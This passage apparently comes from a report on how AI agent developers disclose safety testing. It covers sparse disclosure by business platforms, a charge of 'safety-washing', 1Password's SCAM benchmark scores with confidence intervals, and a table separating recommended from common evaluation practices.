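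Business platforms disclosed the least. The researchers found no information for 66% of these platforms' safety fields, compared with 44% for chat applications. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had penetration-tested its agent platform, but gave neither the method nor the results. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against hidden instructions, but the researchers found no safety evaluation method or results for its own browser agent, Comet. Neither case is a method-only release, because HubSpot claimed only that a test took place and Perplexity's research was general.

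Staufer and colleagues argue that this pattern suggests a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety principles but are selective about the evidence needed to judge the risk. The gap between capability and safety reporting gives the charge some support, because a developer that publishes a coding score has shown that it can test its agent and report a number. But public documents cannot show that a company is holding back a bad result. Some companies may have no safety results at all, which would be a different failing and possibly a worse one.

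The paper reports no developer's reasons for withholding results, and the researchers treated their correspondence with companies as confidential. Their own explanation for the business platforms is that the platform's maker and its customer build each agent together, and neither fully sees or controls the other's part. A platform maker cannot test every agent its customers might build, but it could test a few typical ones on synthetic tasks. The explanation therefore accounts better for the lack of a rate from real use than for the lack of any safety result.

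### Scores from simulated work

Some vendors publish tests of this kind. The password-manager company 1Password has a benchmark called SCAM, which tested eight models on 30 scenarios of simulated work. Their scores ranged from 35% to 92%. If each scenario counted as one pass or fail, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 21% to 53% for the worst model and 77% to 98% for the best. These do not overlap, so 30 scenarios are enough to show a real difference between the two, which could help a company choose a model for an agent.

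The scores don't measure how 1Password's own products behave when customers use them. As with the synthetic claims, a reader can't estimate a real-world failure rate from the 92% figure without knowing which configuration customers run and how often similar situations arise. A vendor could publish a demanding test of other companies' models without disclosing anything about its own agent.

The claims vendor would tell insurers more by publishing its own agent's score on synthetic claims, as long as it made clear that the score did not come from real claims.

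### Which practices are settled

The following table separates what guidance recommends from what developers commonly do. The counts come from the AI Agent Index.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Showing that a model evaluation is valid and reproducible | Required by the EU code, for model providers that sign it |
| Reporting the purpose, method, tested system and limits | Recommended by ISED, and mostly by OpenAI |
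| Giving a confidence interval with a score | Recommended by ISED |
| Checking automated grades against human judgement | Recommended by NAAIMES |
| Publishing a scorecard of safety by configuration | Proposed by Gringras |
| Referring to a published AI safety framework | Common: 15 of 30 agents |
| Running a bug bounty or accepting reports of vulnerabilities | Common: 18 of 30 agents |
| Publishing internal safety results | Uncommon: no more than 5 of 30 agents |

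Most developers of these products don't publish safety results, so the claims vendor isn't breaking an established industry norm by keeping its rate private. But none of the institutes recommends withholding results, so the vendor can't cite their guidance as permission. Whether it is justified depends on its reasons and on what it releases instead.
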